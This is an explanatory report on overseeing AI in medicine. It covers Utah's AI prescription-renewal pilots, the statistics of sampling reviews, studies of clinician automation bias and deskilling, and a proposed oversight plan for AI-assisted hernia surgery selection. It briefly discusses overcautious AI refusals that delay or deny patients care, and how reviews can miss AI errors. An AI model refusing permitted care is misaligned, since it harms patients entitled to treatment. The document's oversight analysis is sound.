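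The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and its doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of it for later phases.

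### The licensing board's protest

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to immediately suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the pilot's drug list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

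The state refused the next day, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. This addressed the immediate safety concern but not the objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians also opposes letting AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time.

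The protest still changed the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written two weeks later, proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. For blood thinners, it proposed that the software ask about bleeding before every refill and send anyone who reported it to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The state's slides mention one drug removed, while HealthDay reports two.

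The memorandum also deals with missing records, which will affect any selection software. The national database shows which medicines patients have collected, but not their kidney function or why a doctor stopped a drug. Officials considered allowing renewals only for patients who shared their full records or had a free video appointment. They rejected this rule because some patients would have neither, and about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. Doctronic would instead have to recommend one of the two and record why a patient declined. The rejected rule would have made the average decision safer but excluded some of the people with the least access to care.

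The newer pilots apply some of these lessons. Nolla met with the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. It must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's patients check in weekly and that those who aren't improving go to a clinician. In another pilot, Expect Fitness drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists review every plan at first. August AI will renew prescriptions as Doctronic does, but with outside evaluators and a formula for rating each drug's risk, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*.

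### What 250 clean reviews show

If reviewers check 250 decisions and find no errors, the software may still be making some. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). After 250 decisions without an error, reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/250, or 1.2%. If the true rate were 0.5%, they would still find no errors in 250 decisions about 29% of the time.

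This limit assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 70%, 250 reviews are equivalent to 175 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 1.7%.

Reviewers also have to count how many patients had a hard stop. Nolla can leave prior review after 100 patients if it misses no hard stops, but if only ten of those patients had one, its ability to catch them has been tested only ten times. A system that missed a quarter of all hard stops would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

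Sampling is even less effective at catching rare errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions a month and five are wrong. A reviewer who checks a random 10% has a 90% chance of missing any particular error and about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. With a 5% sample, the lower end of Doctronic's range, the chance of missing all five is 77%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to check about 45% of the decisions.

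Over a year, checking a 10% sample would almost certainly find at least one error. But it would find only about six of the 60, and the other 54 or so patients would get no help unless the hospital went back and searched for similar cases.

A hospital can catch many more errors by choosing which decisions to check. Suppose the software refuses 100 of 1,000 patients and makes five errors, all of them wrong refusals. A surgeon who reviews every refusal checks as many cases as one who reviews a random 10% of patients, but will see all five errors and may catch them. Random samples are still necessary because they can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for.

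### The surgeon's time

Where surgeons are scarce, checking the software takes up time it is meant to save them. Suppose a surgeon needs 20 minutes to assess a referral, and software handles the referrals but passes one in five to the surgeon for a full assessment. The table shows how many patients ten hours of the surgeon's time would then cover.

| How the surgeon checks the other four in five | Patients covered in ten hours |
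|---|---|
| No software: the surgeon assesses everyone | 30 |
| Every decision, 15 minutes each | 37 |
| Every decision, 5 minutes each | 75 |
| A 10% sample, 5 minutes each | 136 |
| No checks | 150 |

Thoroughly checking every decision barely increases the number of patients a surgeon can cover. A five-minute check more than doubles it, provided that five minutes is enough to read the original letter. Reviewing every case afterwards takes as long as reviewing it beforehand, so patients get an answer sooner but the surgeon saves no time.

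Dropping the 10% sample would add only 14 patients, because escalated cases already take up most of the ten hours. The hospital would gain more by reducing needless escalations, as long as it didn't miss cases the surgeon should see. At Doctronic's 28% escalation rate, the surgeon could cover at most about 107 patients, even with no other checks.

Hospitals can also give some of the checking to other staff, which leaves surgeons more time for judgements that need their expertise. A nurse can confirm that the summary matches the referral letter, which would have caught the mistake about heart failure.

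### Deference, overrides and lost skill

All these calculations assume that reviewers can recognise a wrong answer. Experiments suggest that they often can't when the AI has already given one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors given flawed advice scored about 73%, and the others scored 85%. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

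Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. This is a concern for district hospitals, where the reviewer is likely to have less training than a surgeon.

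Reviewers can also do harm by overruling good advice. In the earlier example, a surgeon makes the right choice for 85% of patients and an AI system does so for 95%, with unrelated mistakes. They will disagree about roughly 185 of every 1,000 patients, and the AI will be right about 142 of those. Review adds nothing if the surgeon always defers to the AI, and if the surgeon always overrules it, the result is the same as the surgeon deciding alone. Review helps only if the surgeon can tell which 43 or so disagreements are the AI's mistakes.

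Doctors don't always seem to manage this. Barone and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that chance could explain. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-4 alone did considerably better than either group. In Utah, the second physician usually disagreed with the first one's request for more information, so many of those requests may have delayed a refill for no benefit.

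Access to an LLM sometimes improves decisions. In another trial that Barone and colleagues describe, 92 physicians chose treatments for five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Neither trial concerned surgery, and the physicians were using the LLM as an adviser rather than checking a decision it had already made.

Google's study of its experimental medical system AMIE comes closer to that job. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues had AMIE interview actors playing patients in 60 scripted cases. AMIE could take a history but not give individual medical advice. After the conversation, it drafted a diagnosis and a plan, which a primary care physician edited and approved. This was still prior review, because nothing went to the patient without the physician's approval.

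Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other primary care physicians did the same interviews under the same restriction. AMIE's drafts led to better final decisions than theirs did, and physicians reviewed them in less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work. The arrangement would suit surgery, since software could collect a patient's history overnight and a surgeon could decide in the morning. But the study used actors with scripted illnesses, so it can't show how often a tired reviewer would miss an error in a real clinic.

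Reviewers may also get worse at the task they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines this at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% when the same doctors worked without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Selecting patients is a different skill from spotting growths, but a surgeon who only approves recommendations gets less practice at selecting patients, and a trainee may never learn how.

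Reviewers can guard against both deference to the software and loss of skill by deciding on a random share of patients before seeing the software's answer. This keeps them in practice, and comparing these decisions with their others shows how much the software's answer influences the reviewers.

### What would carry over to surgery

Several features of Utah's pilots would work for surgical selection. A hospital could set a pass mark before it starts, as Nolla's agreement does. It could also count cases separately for each type of operation, since an AI's good advice about hernias doesn't show that its advice about bowel cancer is good. Doctronic's contract requires the company to report how often physicians agree with denials as well as approvals, and a hospital should demand the same for refusals of surgery.

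Utah's numbers would be harder to copy. A hospital that sees 20 hernia patients a month would need more than a year to review 250 decisions, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned that vendors may change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget. If every update restarted the count, the hospital might never finish prior review.

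Mistakes in the pilots are also easier to correct than surgical ones. Someone who gets the wrong acne cream can stop using it, and Doctronic's patients already have a prescription that a clinician once thought appropriate. An operation is mostly irreversible, so retrospective review can't replace a check beforehand by someone who has examined the patient. Surgical outcomes also take longer to appear. Nolla can learn within weeks whether a patient's skin is improving, while a hernia can come back years after a repair.

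The largest difference is what happens after a refusal. When Doctronic's software turned down a request from an Axios reporter, it transferred the reporter to a doctor on video. An overcautious refusal therefore delays a Utah patient, but in a district with no other route to a surgeon, it could leave a patient without the operation.

### An oversight plan for a district hospital

Suppose a district hospital sees 100 adults a month with a suspected hernia. An associate clinician examines patients and operates, and a surgeon in the regional capital can advise by telephone for four hours a month. A trial has shown that the software improves associate clinicians' choices. The figures below are illustrative, but another hospital could work out its own the same way.

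The software is allowed to take a history in the patient's language, explain repair and watchful waiting, estimate operative risk with a validated model, and suggest whether and how soon to operate. It is not allowed to refuse anyone, obtain consent, or advise on children, pregnant women or emergencies. It is also not allowed to tell a caller to stay at home, because for someone in a distant village that amounts to a refusal. The clinician examines every patient before deciding.

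Some answers trigger an immediate handover.

| Trigger | Who takes over | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A hard, painful lump, or vomiting | The associate clinician, who arranges emergency surgery or a transfer | At once |
| Breathlessness, chest pain or a blood thinner | The associate clinician, then the surgeon if still in doubt | Before anyone books an operation |
| Missing or conflicting information | A nurse, who repeats the questions | Within two days |
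| A relative answering, or signs of fear or pressure | A nurse, who talks to the patient alone | Before consent |
| A request for a person | A nurse or the associate clinician | Within two days |

If nobody responds in time, the patient keeps his place and the hospital counts the delay as a failure. Silence never becomes a refusal.

For the first 300 patients, or about three months, the associate clinician records a decision before seeing the software's advice, and the surgeon settles any disagreements. This stage will take more than four hours of the surgeon's time a month. The hospital moves to the next stage only if the software missed no emergencies and matched the final decision in at least 95% of cases. The clinician then sees the advice before deciding, except for ten patients a month chosen at random.

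The surgeon's four hours then go mainly to patients who might not get an operation.

| What someone checks each month | Who checks it | Number | Surgeon's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful cases | Surgeon | All, about 15 | 120 minutes |
| Proposed refusals | Surgeon, using the clinician's findings | All, about 25 | 100 minutes |
| Proposed operations | Surgeon | 5 of about 60 | 20 minutes |
| Counselling transcripts | Nurse who speaks the patient's language | 10 | None |

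The surgeon always checks every proposed refusal, rather than a sample, before it takes effect. Three months produce only about 75 refusals, so even if the surgeon found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 4%. After a year, with about 300 refusals and no errors, that upper limit would fall to 1%. Proposed operations need fewer checks by the surgeon because the clinician has already examined those patients and will see them again in theatre. Before any operation, the clinician also asks the patient to explain the operation and the alternatives, whatever the transcript shows.

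The hospital gives each patient it turns down the reason in writing and aloud, along with a free number to call. Anyone who appeals sees a different clinician within two weeks, or the surgeon by video if the hospital has only one clinician. A community health worker contacts all refused patients after one, six and twelve months. After the scheme's first year, this comes to about 75 contacts a month, or 12 to 13 hours at ten minutes each. On each visit, the surgeon also examines a random sample of refused patients, aiming for 60 a year. If none of the 60 should have had surgery, the rate of wrongful refusal is probably below 5%.

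The hospital switches the software off at once if it misses an emergency, or if a refusal takes effect without a clinician's decision. The hospital goes back to the first stage after any update to the model, or if agreement falls below 95% over three months. The surgeon tests for deference by sending the clinician six written cases every three months, two of them with deliberately wrong advice. If the clinician accepts the wrong advice in both, the hospital goes back to having the clinician decide first.

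The software also stops giving advice against surgery if health workers lose touch with more than one in ten patients who were refused surgery, or if the surgeon is no longer available to check refusals. If the hospital loses the only person who can operate, the software stops recommending operations there and helps only with explanations and referrals elsewhere. Permission to use it expires after 12 months unless the hospital can show what happened to the patients it turned down.
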